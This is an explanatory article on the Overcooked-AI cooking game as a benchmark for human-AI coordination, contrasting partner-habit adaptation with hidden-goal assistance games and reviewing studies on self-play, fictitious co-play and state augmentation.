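# Overcooked-AI as a test of coordination, and the variants that hide the goal

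## The cooking game and the two things an assistant may not know

Overcooked-AI is a two-player cooking game that researchers use to measure how well an artificial agent works with a partner, especially a human one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built it as a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. They wanted a setting in which coordination is difficult but deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error on a numerical reward, still works well. In *OvercookedV2*, a redesign of the game, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) call the original one of the most popular benchmarks for coordination.

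A helper often has to find out what the other person wants, as well as coordinate with them. Overcooked-AI players don't have to find this out, because both know from the start that the goal is to deliver onion soup. Whether results in the game are evidence of an AI's ability to assist people therefore depends on what the AI is unsure about while it plays.

### Rules and kitchens

The kitchen is a small grid. Each player controls a cook, who can carry only onions, dishes and soups. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while it cooks, take the soup out with a dish and carry it to a serving point. Both players receive a reward of 20 for each delivery.

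At every time step, each player picks one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact". The effect of interacting depends on the tile the cook faces. The cook can take an onion or a dish from a dispenser, put an onion in a pot, or set an item down on an empty counter. One soup takes nine interactions (six for the onions, one to pick up a dish, one to fill it, and one to serve) and many moves between tiles. A later release of the code has an optional setting that requires one more interaction to start the cooking. Carroll and colleagues ran games of 400 time steps and used the total reward as the score, so 200 points means ten soups. Both players can always see the whole kitchen and each other.

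The original game has five layouts. Carroll and colleagues designed most of them to create a particular difficulty, either with movement or with strategy. *MARS-RA* (2026) and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describe the floor plans in more detail.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the players have to manage |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room with a single pot and a single serving point | Staying out of each other's way while keeping the pot busy |
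| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate kitchens, one with onions far away and serving close by, the other the reverse | Taking the jobs that suit each side |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow loop with the busy stations in two opposite corners | Walking in compatible directions and using both pots |
| Forced Coordination | Two closed-off halves, neither of which has everything a soup needs | Handing items across, since neither cook can serve a soup alone |
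| Counter Circuit | A larger loop around a central counter, with stations on different sides | Realising that it pays to pass onions over the counter |

None of the five offers a choice of dish. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* that all of them supply only onions and "admit a single fixed recipe". Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) had their players make tomato soup instead in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, but there is still only one soup and everyone knows which it is.

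### One reward that both players know

Formally, such a game is a multi-agent Markov decision process. It has a set of states (every possible arrangement of cooks, items and pots), a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that determines the next state from the current state and the players' actions, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Carroll and colleagues write the reward as a function of the state alone. The slightly more general form R(s, a), where s is the state and a is both players' actions together, makes comparison with other games easier. The whole team shares one reward function, and both players know it.

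Both players know the reward and can see the whole kitchen, so either could in principle work out an ideal plan for both. Gessler and colleagues observe that two players who do this will fail to coordinate only if they choose incompatible plans. Strouse and colleagues give the everyday example of two agents who meet head on and can pass each other on either side. Either solution works as long as both agents choose the same one.

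Carroll and colleagues describe a less trivial clash in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen. The human stands near the dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs onions. Given the floor plan, it would be best for the human to add an onion and the AI to deliver the soup, but the human is visibly going for a plate. An AI that assumes optimal play predicts that the human will turn round, so it keeps heading for its own dish dispenser and duplicates the human's work. It mispredicts the human's next action even though it is right that the human's goal is more soup.

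### A reward that only the human knows

An assistance game changes one element of this setup by making the reward depend on something only the human can see. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition that later work builds on, and its abbreviation, CIRL, is another name for this kind of game. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. In the cooperative version, the observer is also a player, on the same team as the person being observed.

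The definition keeps the states, actions and transition rule. It adds a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R(s, a; θ) that depends on the true parameter θ, and a prior, which is a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ. Play begins with a draw from the prior. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward.

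In a kitchen, θ could be which soup earns the reward, but it can be any information that determines the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea in a Minecraft building game and also mentions a programming task in which θ is the set of tests that the finished code should pass. Because the two players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that neither incentive has to be built in separately.

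Recent versions vary the details. In Lazarski and Fisac (2026), *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the human moves first at each step and the robot responds. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the pair play many rounds, each with its own θ, and the assistant sees the reward after every round. In the 2016 definition, the assistant chooses its actions using only past states and actions. This difference matters for test design because, if the goal stays the same for a whole game, an assistant that sees the score can serve one soup of each kind and note which one scored, without looking at the human.

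### Why a fixed human leaves one player and a hidden fact

Planning for two players who know different things is hard. It gets much easier if the human's policy is fixed, so that her choices depend only on the state of the kitchen and her goal, not on the assistant's reasoning or plans.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cooking game in which a human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot does not know which. If she chooses each ingredient by looking only at her recipe and at what the two of them have already prepared, the robot can treat her as part of the environment. The robot is then the only decision-maker, and the recipe is a part of the state that it cannot see.

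The technical name for a problem of this form is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The robot deals with it by keeping a belief, meaning a probability for each recipe, and revising that belief by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with goal θ would act this way

Suppose the robot starts out thinking the human is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich. A human who wants soup reaches for a tomato first 60 per cent of the time, while one who wants a sandwich does so by mistake 10 per cent of the time. If she reaches for a tomato first, the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants soup rises from 50 to about 86 per cent. If she takes meat instead, and is equally likely to do that for either recipe, the estimate stays at 50 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues train their assistants on this kind of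 one-player problem, and credit the general result to Shah and others in 2020.

The simplification fails once the human plans around the robot's belief, for instance by starting with a tomato because it is a clear hint. Her behaviour then depends on the robot's plans, so the robot can no longer treat her as a fixed part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an equivalent one-player problem still exists, but its player is an imaginary coordinator who chooses both the robot's action and a rule telling the human what to do under each possible goal. In the meal example, each player has four options per step (three ingredients or nothing), so the coordinator faces 4² × 4 = 64 combinations with two recipes and more than four million with ten. Malik and colleagues found a way to reduce these to the robot's own four options without losing the optimal solution.

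Carroll and colleagues used the same method on the original game. They trained a network to imitate recorded human play, and used this "human model" in place of a human partner. They treated the model as part of the environment and trained an agent on the resulting one-player game. The agent has no recipe to infer, so anything it still has to learn is about how the model moves.

### Goals and habits

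An assistant may lack two kinds of information about its partner. One is her goal, θ. The other is whatever else shapes her behaviour, such as which way she walks round the ring, whether she uses the second pot, how skilled she is, or what she wrongly believes about the game. We call these her habits, φ. Her policy, π(a | s; θ, φ), depends on both her goal and her habits, but habits are not part of the reward, R(s, a; θ).

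This reference sorts cooking games by φ for convenience, but neither the letter nor the sorting is standard. The closest published work is De Peuter and Kaski's *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), which studies an assistant that gives advice. The assistant is unsure about both the person's reward function and her "biases", a term that covers limits on her reasoning, misunderstandings of the problem and gaps in her knowledge. (The notation may confuse readers of the CIRL papers, because it uses ω for the reward and θ for the biases.) De Peuter and Kaski also compare their problem with zero-shot coordination, the task of working well with a partner never met in training, and note that all participants in that task know the reward function.

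An unknown is part of the goal if changing it, while keeping every move in a finished game the same, could change the assistant's score. Three onion soups in the original game are worth 60 points whether the partner walked clockwise or anticlockwise. In a game where the human wanted tomato soup, the same three soups might be worth nothing. A partner who dislikes fetching plates has a preference in the ordinary sense, but it counts as a habit unless her dislike lowers the assistant's score.

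In planning, a partner's goals and habits are both hidden variables, and an assistant can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about either. But mistakes about them have different consequences. An assistant that misjudges its partner's habits gets in her way or waits for an onion that never arrives, but any soup it delivers still counts. If it misjudges her goal, it can work with her smoothly for the whole game and deliver the wrong soup.

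The game's designer can separate the two exactly, because the designer writes the reward function, but an assistant inside the game cannot always do so by watching. A partner who keeps taking tomatoes may want tomato soup, or she may just be standing next to the tomatoes. De Peuter and Kaski cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observations are not always enough to identify both a person's biases and her reward.

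### Self-play, cross-play and best response

The original game has a single goal, so research on it is about φ. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. The drop from the self-play score to the cross-play score measures how much worse agents do with unfamiliar partners. Gessler and colleagues regard this drop as an easy way to estimate performance with new partners, because if agents from two runs of the same method cannot work together, they are unlikely to do well with other agents, let alone with people.

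*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy game to show how such a drop can arise even when everybody knows the reward. Two players each choose one of ten levers and score 1 point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together soon agree on a lever and score 1 every time. Strangers have no such agreement, so they score 0.1 on average. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, it becomes the best choice with a stranger because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play never settles on that lever, because a pair that trains together can always score more by agreeing on another.

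A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner policy. The partner may be a single human model, as in the one-player game of Carroll and colleagues, or a pool. Strouse and colleagues trained agents with a pool of frozen self-play partners, saved at several stages of training so that the pool would contain different conventions and levels of skill, which are differences in φ. In an assistance game the partner's behaviour also varies with θ, so a best response has to do well on average over the goals the partner might have.

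### Four conditions for a test of assistance

The definition of an assistance game allows even games with a single possible goal, where Θ has one member, and games in which the goal makes no difference to what the assistant should do. A cooking game meant to test assistance has to exclude both kinds, and it does if it meets four conditions.

1. The goal varies, and the assistant cannot see it. In the definition, chance draws θ from a prior and only the human observes the result. If θ can take just one value, R(s, a; θ) is the same thing as R(s, a), and the game is an ordinary multi-agent Markov decision process. The same happens if the orders change but appear on the assistant's screen, because the goal is then part of the visible state.

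2. The human knows the goal. If neither player knows it, they have to explore together, and watching her tells the assistant nothing about the goal that it could not find out for itself.

3. The assistant's score depends on the goal. Both players receive R(s, a; θ). If the assistant earns 20 points for any soup while the human privately cares which one it is, then her taste is a habit as far as the assistant's training is concerned.

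4. The assistant's best action depends on the goal, and the human's behaviour gives evidence of it. No clause of the definition requires this, but without it the hidden goal is idle. An assistant that should fetch a plate whatever the human wants can ignore what she wants. And if she behaves the same way under every goal, Bayes' rule hands back the prior, so the assistant can do no better than to play for the average human.

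How much evidence the human can give depends partly on how the assistant interprets her moves. Lazarski and Fisac analyse a human and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. At a certain point, the human's only best move for the first shape is to place a block at the side, while for the second shape a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. If the robot assumes she acts as if she were alone, and starts with belief b in the first shape, seeing a block at the side raises that belief to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes her to be. A starting belief of 25 per cent can therefore rise only to 40 per cent, so the robot still favours the second shape, and a human who wants the first has no move that would prevent the mistake. A robot that reads her moves as deliberate hints can exceed this limit. Recipes can create the same difficulty. If two soups both begin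 with an onion, the assistant may learn nothing from the first onion, and if they differ only in the last ingredient, most of the work is done before the assistant can infer which soup the human wants.

The original game fails the first condition in all five kitchens. Its Θ contains only onion soup, so an agent can get the highest possible score without being able to find out what a person wants.

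## The view that the original game tests adaptation to a partner

The original game may still show how well an agent adapts to the way a person plays, and its creators built it for that purpose. The developers call it a benchmark for "fully cooperative human-AI task performance" on its page in PyPI, the public index of Python software, titled *Cooperative multi-agent environment based on Overcooked*. They write that agents should "split up tasks on the fly and coordinate effectively". On this view, an agent in the original game is unsure only about its partner's habits, φ, and a low score with a new partner means that the agent failed to adapt to those habits.

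### Why a partner's mistake is costly

By 2019, agents trained with self-play and related methods had done well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft, although they had never played with a human in training. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this worked because the games are competitive. In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who plays badly can only help the agent. In a common-payoff game, both players receive the same reward, so a human's mistake lowers the agent's score too, especially if the agent's strategy depends on the human playing well.

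Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small game trees, in which the AI chooses left or right and then the human does. In the competitive tree, the AI assumes that the human will leave it with as few points as possible, so it goes right, expecting 3. The human makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the best outcome is worth 8 to both players and lies down the left branch, so the AI goes left and expects the human to make the choice that leads there. She chooses wrongly and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree. The AI knew what every outcome was worth but mispredicted her choice.

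A partner can cause this kind of failure without playing badly. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. However, mixed teams of humans and AIs had performed well in Dota and in a capture-the-flag game. Carroll and colleagues replied that those teams may have succeeded because of the AI's individual ability. To separate ability from coordination, they needed a game in which even a skilled player depends on their partner.

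### What it is worth to know the goal

The formal argument for this view uses the value of information, a measure from decision theory of how much better someone can expect to do by learning a fact before acting. For the goal θ it is

value of knowing θ = E_θ[ max_π V(π; θ) ] − max_π E_θ[ V(π; θ) ]

Here V(π; θ) is the assistant's expected score from policy π if the goal is θ, and E_θ is the average over the goals the assistant considers possible. In the first term, the assistant learns the goal and then picks the best policy for it. In the second, it must pick one policy for all the possible goals, though that policy may include watching the human and reacting to what she does.

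The original game has only one possible goal, so there is nothing to average over, the two terms are equal, and the value of knowing θ is zero. Bayes' rule gives the same result. A belief that starts at 100 per cent stays there whatever the human does, so the assistant cannot learn anything about the recipe from her moves.

The following example shows what changes with a second recipe. Its numbers are invented, except for the 20 points per soup. Suppose a pair has time to make ten soups, and the assistant's choices determine which kind they make. In one version, both players know the recipe. In the other, the human wants onion or tomato soup with equal probability, only the kind she wants earns points, and the assistant cannot see the score. If the assistant watches her for the time it takes to make one soup, it learns for certain which kind she wants, but the pair makes only nine.

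| What the assistant does | One recipe, known to both | Two equally likely recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Starts cooking one kind at once and sticks to it | 200 | 100 on average |
| Watches for the time of one soup, then follows the human | 180 | 180 |
| Knows the recipe from the start | 200 | 200 |

With two equally likely recipes, an assistant that commits to one without watching the human makes ten scoring soups half the time and none the other half, for an average of 100 points. Watching first raises the average to 180, so the ability to infer the goal adds 80 points. Being told the recipe would add another 20, which is the value of information in the formula, because the best policy without being told is to watch. More generally, if the assistant starts out with probability p that the human wants the more likely soup, committing to that soup scores 200p on average, and watching is better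 whenever p is below 0.9. The original game has one recipe, so p is 1 and watching to find out the goal only loses a soup.

The example depends on hiding the score. A player who could see the score would average 190 points by serving one soup as a guess and switching if it earned nothing.

The same formula applies to habits, with φ in place of θ, and the value can be positive even when the recipe is known. Suppose the partner is equally likely to prefer walking clockwise or counterclockwise around the Coordination Ring kitchen. The pair makes ten soups if the assistant walks in a compatible direction, but only six if it doesn't, because they keep blocking each other. An assistant that picks a direction and never changes it averages 160 points. One that watches for as long as it takes to make one soup and then matches its partner gets 180, and one that knows the partner's habit in advance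 gets 200.

### Training with and without a human model

Carroll and colleagues predicted that agents trained with other AIs would do much worse with people, and that human data would help. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs of people playing together for about 1,200 time steps. They discarded games that ended early and games that scored below roughly what one person could score alone. This left about 16 games per kitchen, with the fewest, 12, for Forced Coordination.

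They then split each kitchen's games at random into two sets and trained a separate network to imitate the players in each set, a method called behaviour cloning. They used one network as the human model for training agents and held back the other, the "proxy human", to stand in for a real person in tests. Both sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other player, so the researchers added a rule that made a network take a random action after three steps in the same position. When each network played with a copy of itself, most scored about as well as an average human in three of the kitchens, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

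The experiment compared agents that differed mainly in the partner they had prepared for.

| Agent | Partner it prepared for |
|---|---|
| Self-play agent | A copy of itself |
| Population agent | Two other learning agents, in a group of three where a modified copy of the best regularly replaces the worst |
| Joint planner | A partner who follows the near-optimal plan for both players; it plans again after every step |
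| Human-model agent | The human model |
| Human-model planner | The human model |
| Imitator | None, since it is the human model itself |
| Gold standard | The proxy human, which the other agents meet only in the test |

Each agent then played with the proxy human and was scored over the usual 400 steps. The self-play and population agents scored extremely well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy they struggled even to match the imitator. The human-model agent did better than both and came closer to the gold standard. These agents all learned with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, made the same soup and received the same reward, so an unclear goal cannot account for the differences. Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between the human-model agent and the gold standard to inaccuracies in the human model, so the gap roughly measures how much score an agent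 loses by being slightly wrong about φ.

The planners provide an even cleaner comparison because they start with the rules and the reward and do not have to learn them by trial and error, although the computation was feasible in only two kitchens. The joint planner did better when paired with itself than the self-play agent did with itself, but it fell far below the gold standard when paired with the proxy. Much of the drop seemed to come from its assumption that its partner would move optimally, when human play is much slower. A planner that was given the proxy's exact policy did better.

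But a planner with a slightly wrong model of its partner could do much worse. When the human-model planner played with the proxy, the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. This was partly because the researchers had removed all randomness from both players to keep the planning manageable, so neither could break out of the loop by chance. The planning results show how much an accurate model of the partner can help, but they do not show that an inaccurate one is better than none.

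### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues next tested the agents with human partners. They recruited 60 people and assigned each to one type of agent: self-play, population or human-model. Everyone played in all five kitchens. The human-model agent had the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, showed a significant effect of agent type (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the human-model agent scored higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). In some cases, people scored significantly higher with it than pairs of humans had scored together.

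The lead over self-play is less secure than it appears from these figures. Before the analysis, the researchers removed 41 games because the person did nothing, the game ended early, or the person mainly watched the agent or got in its way. They guessed that some participants, who knew that their partner was an AI, were trying to find out what would make it fail. In an analysis of all the data, the lead over the population agent remained significant, but the lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .06). The exclusions also affect what the study measured. Repeatedly blocking the agent is an unhelpful habit, but removing the games of people who do it still narrows the range of partners in the test.

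The human-model agent's advantage was also smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out how to get the other agents to perform well despite their rigidity, which the proxy human could not do. A good score with a person therefore does not show on its own that the agent adapted, because the person may have adapted instead.

The researchers also used each agent's policy to predict what people would do next in the recorded games. The self-play and population policies predicted human actions poorly, while the human model and the proxy predicted them reasonably well. This supports the researchers' explanation that an agent trained with copies of itself plays as if its human partner were another copy.

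### Pots, routes and right of way

Carroll and colleagues also describe what went wrong when agents and people played together, though they label these observations as speculation.

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents learned to use only the top pot, but people used both. A self-play agent would stand waiting for its human partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the human was filling the bottom one. The human-model agent used either pot, depending on the situation.

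In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually relied on both players moving in one particular direction during each part of the task. People had no such preference, so the two players kept colliding until the human gave way. The human-model agent was more flexible. It tended to adapt to the human's route when carrying onions, but when carrying a plate to a finished soup, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was standing in it.

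In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always took the same path to the serving point after picking up a soup, even when a human in the top right corner was blocking it and another path was open. The people playing with these agents learned to keep out of the way.

The agents in these examples lost time and so delivered fewer soups, but every soup they delivered was the right one. None of the failures came from misunderstanding what the human wanted. A soup is worth the same whichever pot it comes from, whichever route it takes and whoever steps aside. Even a partner's private liking for tomatoes would count as a habit here if the score ignored it.

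The human-model agent adapts only in a limited sense, however. Its network has no memory of earlier steps, so it responds to where the human is standing and what she is holding but cannot gradually work out what kind of partner it has. It also trained with a model that never changes its behaviour, so it could not learn to take advantage of a person who adapts to it. Carroll and colleagues suggest, as future work, an agent that keeps several human models and chooses the most likely one during play. They also acknowledge that training with a human model may have helped only because the model's somewhat random behaviour exposed the agent to a wider variety of states.

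### Fictitious co-play

If the original game tests adaptation to a partner's habits, then practice with partners who have a wide range of habits should help, even if none of them is a model of a real person. Strouse and colleagues tested this with fictitious co-play, a method that uses no human data in training.

In the first stage, the researchers train 32 self-play agents that differ only in the random starting values of their networks. They keep three versions of each agent: the untrained one, one that earns about half the final reward, and the fully trained one. In the second stage, a new agent trains with these 96 frozen partners, so it has to adjust to them. Its network has a memory, so it can use what happened earlier in a game.

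Strouse and colleagues compared the fictitious co-play agent with three others: a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that trained together, and an agent trained with a human model, as Carroll and colleagues had done. They first tested all four with groups of simulated partners that none had trained with, and the fictitious co-play agent did best with every group. It beat the agent trained with a human model even when the partner was a proxy human built from the other half of the recordings used for that model.

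They then removed the less skilled versions from the training pool, leaving only the 32 finished agents. The kitchens and the reward stayed the same.

| Partner in the test | Soups delivered after training with all 96 partners | Soups delivered after training with finished agents only |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

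The effect was large even with the proxy human, so practising with weaker partners also helped with partners who weren't weak. The number of partners mattered less. Performance with the proxy rose from 8.4 soups with four self-play agents in the first stage to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off.

For the human test, the researchers recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with various agents in various kitchens, earned 10 cents per soup, and said after every second game which of the last two partners they preferred. People delivered more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with the agent trained with a human model, the population agent or the self-play agent (p < .001 for each). They also preferred it to all three, though only narrowly to the agent trained with a human model (p = .047). In the Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination kitchens, they sometimes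 preferred another partner.

This is stronger evidence than the study of 60 people, because each participant played with agents from every training method and could compare them directly. Participants also clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model to the population agent, a difference that doesn't appear in the score because they delivered about as many soups with each.

The recordings of these games show the same habits that had caused trouble in 2019. In kitchens with two pots, Strouse and colleagues measured how unevenly each player used them, from 0 (equal use) to 1 (only one pot used). People scored 0.14 and the fictitious co-play agent 0.11, while the other agents strongly favoured a single pot. The fictitious co-play agent also spent more of its time moving than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which may mean that it got stuck behind people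 less often. Some participants noticed such differences, and one complained of partners that "did not adapt well to what I was doing".

Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward function, and that the resulting agents adapt to partners on a single task and are not designed "to infer human preferences in general". Their 96 practice partners differ in convention and skill, but all have the same goal of making the same soup.

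### The same five kitchens in 2026

Researchers still use the game this way. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, and report that almost all focus on covering the range of possible partners. They call the original five layouts the traditional test and use them for their own evaluation.

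Other recent papers state the assumption behind the test more directly. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) write in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* that Overcooked-AI is a suitable testbed because its coordination challenges "arise solely from partner behavior". They are contrasting it with games that hide part of the kitchen, but the description also distinguishes it from games that hide the goal. Yang and colleagues say more narrowly that the five onion kitchens reduce uncertainty about the partner to a purely spatial problem.

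*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, a second paper by the same team (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026), formalizes the assumption. At the start of each game, a partner policy is drawn at random from a pool, and it stays fixed until the game ends. The agent can see the whole kitchen but not the policy, and both players receive one shared reward. An assistance game also begins with a hidden random draw, but of the goal rather than the partner's habits. The agent has to infer these habits from a sequence of moves because they can't be seen in a single view of the kitchen.

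Fictitious co-play has become a standard baseline. In the same paper, it scores 137.7 points in Cramped Room and 36.7 in Forced Coordination with unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 173.0 and 44.3 for the new method. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with six kinds of agent, and their own agent scored significantly higher than the other five, including fictitious co-play. It had trained with a pool of partners across many computer-generated kitchens, which did not include the original five. It had also practised predicting the next state of the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner's moves.

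Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs that the agent forms an estimate of its partner during a game. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether its current partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier did better than chance, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. When they applied it to games with people, the players it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, although the relationship between class and experience was loose.

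The agent also behaves differently with different partners. In one Coordination Ring situation, it holds an onion and can put it in the nearest pot or carry it to the upper pot, which needs only one more. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearest pot, and Zhang and colleagues think it is relying on the partner to bring another onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to fill the upper pot itself so that at least one soup starts cooking. According to Zhang and colleagues, the estimate behind this choice reflects a partner's general skill better than what that partner is about to do.

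## The view that it mostly tests robustness to unfamiliar states

Gessler and colleagues agree that agents trained in the original game often do badly with strangers, but they attribute most of these failures to unfamiliar states rather than poor coordination. A new partner moves or times things slightly differently, and the game soon reaches a state that the agent never encountered in training. The agent then plays badly, whatever its partner does next. On this view, a low score with strangers mainly shows that the agent learned the game too narrowly. They conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

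Their suspicion came from playing with the trained agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, where either player can make a whole soup alone, the agents stopped making progress when the human left plates on several counters. They stood in a corner, or repeatedly put an onion on a counter and picked it up again. A clash of conventions cannot explain this, because the agents could have carried on without help.

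Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes of the drop from self-play to cross-play. Training may have produced a poor strategy. The strategy may be good but work only in states the agent has practised. Or the two agents may have incompatible conventions, which is the only cause Gessler and colleagues count as a "true coordination challenge".

### The Button Game

They illustrate brittleness with a toy problem, the Button Game. Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, and presses one of N buttons. Bob cannot see the pet, but he sees which of 2N light bulbs comes on, and then guesses. Both score +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. With the buttons and bulbs numbered from zero, the wiring follows a simple rule:

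bulb = 2 × button + pet, where pet is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog

If Alice presses button 3, bulb 6 lights up for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Whichever button she presses, an even-numbered bulb means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb means a dog, so Bob can guess correctly with any Alice.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately. Each pair succeeded together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. If an Alice always presses button 3, her Bob sees only bulbs 6 and 7 and never learns what bulb 2 means. The researchers then trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, and he scored perfectly with every partner.

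Understanding the rules of the Button Game is enough for two strangers to coordinate, unlike in the lever game of Hu and colleagues, where strangers who understand the rules perfectly can still choose different levers. Someone who saw only the cross-play scores might conclude instead that the pairs had invented incompatible codes. The pet resembles a hidden goal, since the reward depends on it and only Alice sees it, but Bob has nothing to infer from her behaviour because the bulb identifies the pet whatever she does.

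### Practising from other pairs' states

To find out how much of the cross-play drop in the original game has the same cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with "state augmentation", which works as follows:

1. Pair up the ten agents in every combination, let them play, and save every tenth state of their games.
2. Train each agent with a copy of itself, starting every episode from a randomly chosen saved state.
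3. Discard the saved states and repeat, for ten rounds in total.

Two different agents never train together, so they cannot agree on a convention. They only practise continuing from situations that other pairings produced. Both groups trained for the same number of steps, and the researchers then scored every pairing within each group over 500 games.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Augmented: self-play | Augmented: cross-play | Gap |
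|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

(Rounding accounts for the one-point discrepancy in Forced Coordination.)

In two kitchens, ordinary agents already worked almost as well with unfamiliar partners as with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues think this is because those kitchens have few high-scoring strategies, so an unfamiliar partner rarely does anything unexpected. In Forced Coordination, some ordinary pairings averaged less than one delivery per game, while every augmented pairing did well.

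These agents' networks also had no memory, so they could not learn about their partner from earlier moves. Even so, augmented strangers in Forced Coordination scored 193 points, compared with 200 for agents playing with their own copies. Good play there evidently requires very little inference about φ.

### What the remaining gaps mean

Augmentation closed 87 per cent of the gap in Forced Coordination, 58 per cent in Counter Circuit and 40 per cent in Coordination Ring. By that measure, poor state coverage explains most of the problem in two of the three difficult kitchens, though only slightly more than half in Counter Circuit.

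However, the gap understates the improvement because self-play scores rose too. In Coordination Ring, the average score with strangers doubled to 198, close to the 214 that ordinary agents score with their own copies. A gap of 71 remains, partly because some augmented agents discovered a faster strategy that scores about 300 points in self-play but that a slower partner may not be able to keep up with. The remaining gap therefore reflects differences in both skill and convention, which the experiment does not separate.

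The test also favoured the agents, because they had practised from states that their future test partners had helped to produce. Sharing those states may have led all ten to similar habits, and they all came from the same algorithm. Gessler and colleagues did not pair them with people or with human models, so the result does not show that augmentation would prevent the collisions and the waiting at the wrong pot that troubled human players in 2019.

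Robustness to unfamiliar states is also hard to separate from adaptation to a partner, because both players can see the whole kitchen and many habits are visible in the current state. An agent that starts an episode facing a partner who is coming the other way round the ring is practising both an unfamiliar state and how to deal with someone who walks that way. Better state coverage can therefore be one way to adapt to φ.

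### Unit tests for cooks

Four years earlier, a similar training method had produced a more mixed result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) argued that an average score hides rare failures, and that these failures are hard to detect in human trials without huge samples because people vary. They borrowed unit tests from software engineering. Each test puts the agent in a situation where the right move is obvious and checks whether it makes that move in time.

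| What the test checks | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to states: the right move hardly depends on the partner | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Robustness to partners | Both cooks hold the same item, and the partner is closer to where it is needed | Put the item down |
| Robustness to partners, using memory | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's jobs |

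Knott and colleagues developed the method in the original kitchens and ran their main experiments in four new ones. None of the agents they trained with deep reinforcement learning scored above 65 per cent. To check the tests themselves, they ran a hand-written planner, which passed 86 per cent of the state tests and 95 per cent of the partner tests. It even passed 75 per cent of the memory tests, although it makes almost no use of past moves. The trained agents' low scores support Gessler and colleagues' view, since many of the situations where the agents failed require little or no coordination.

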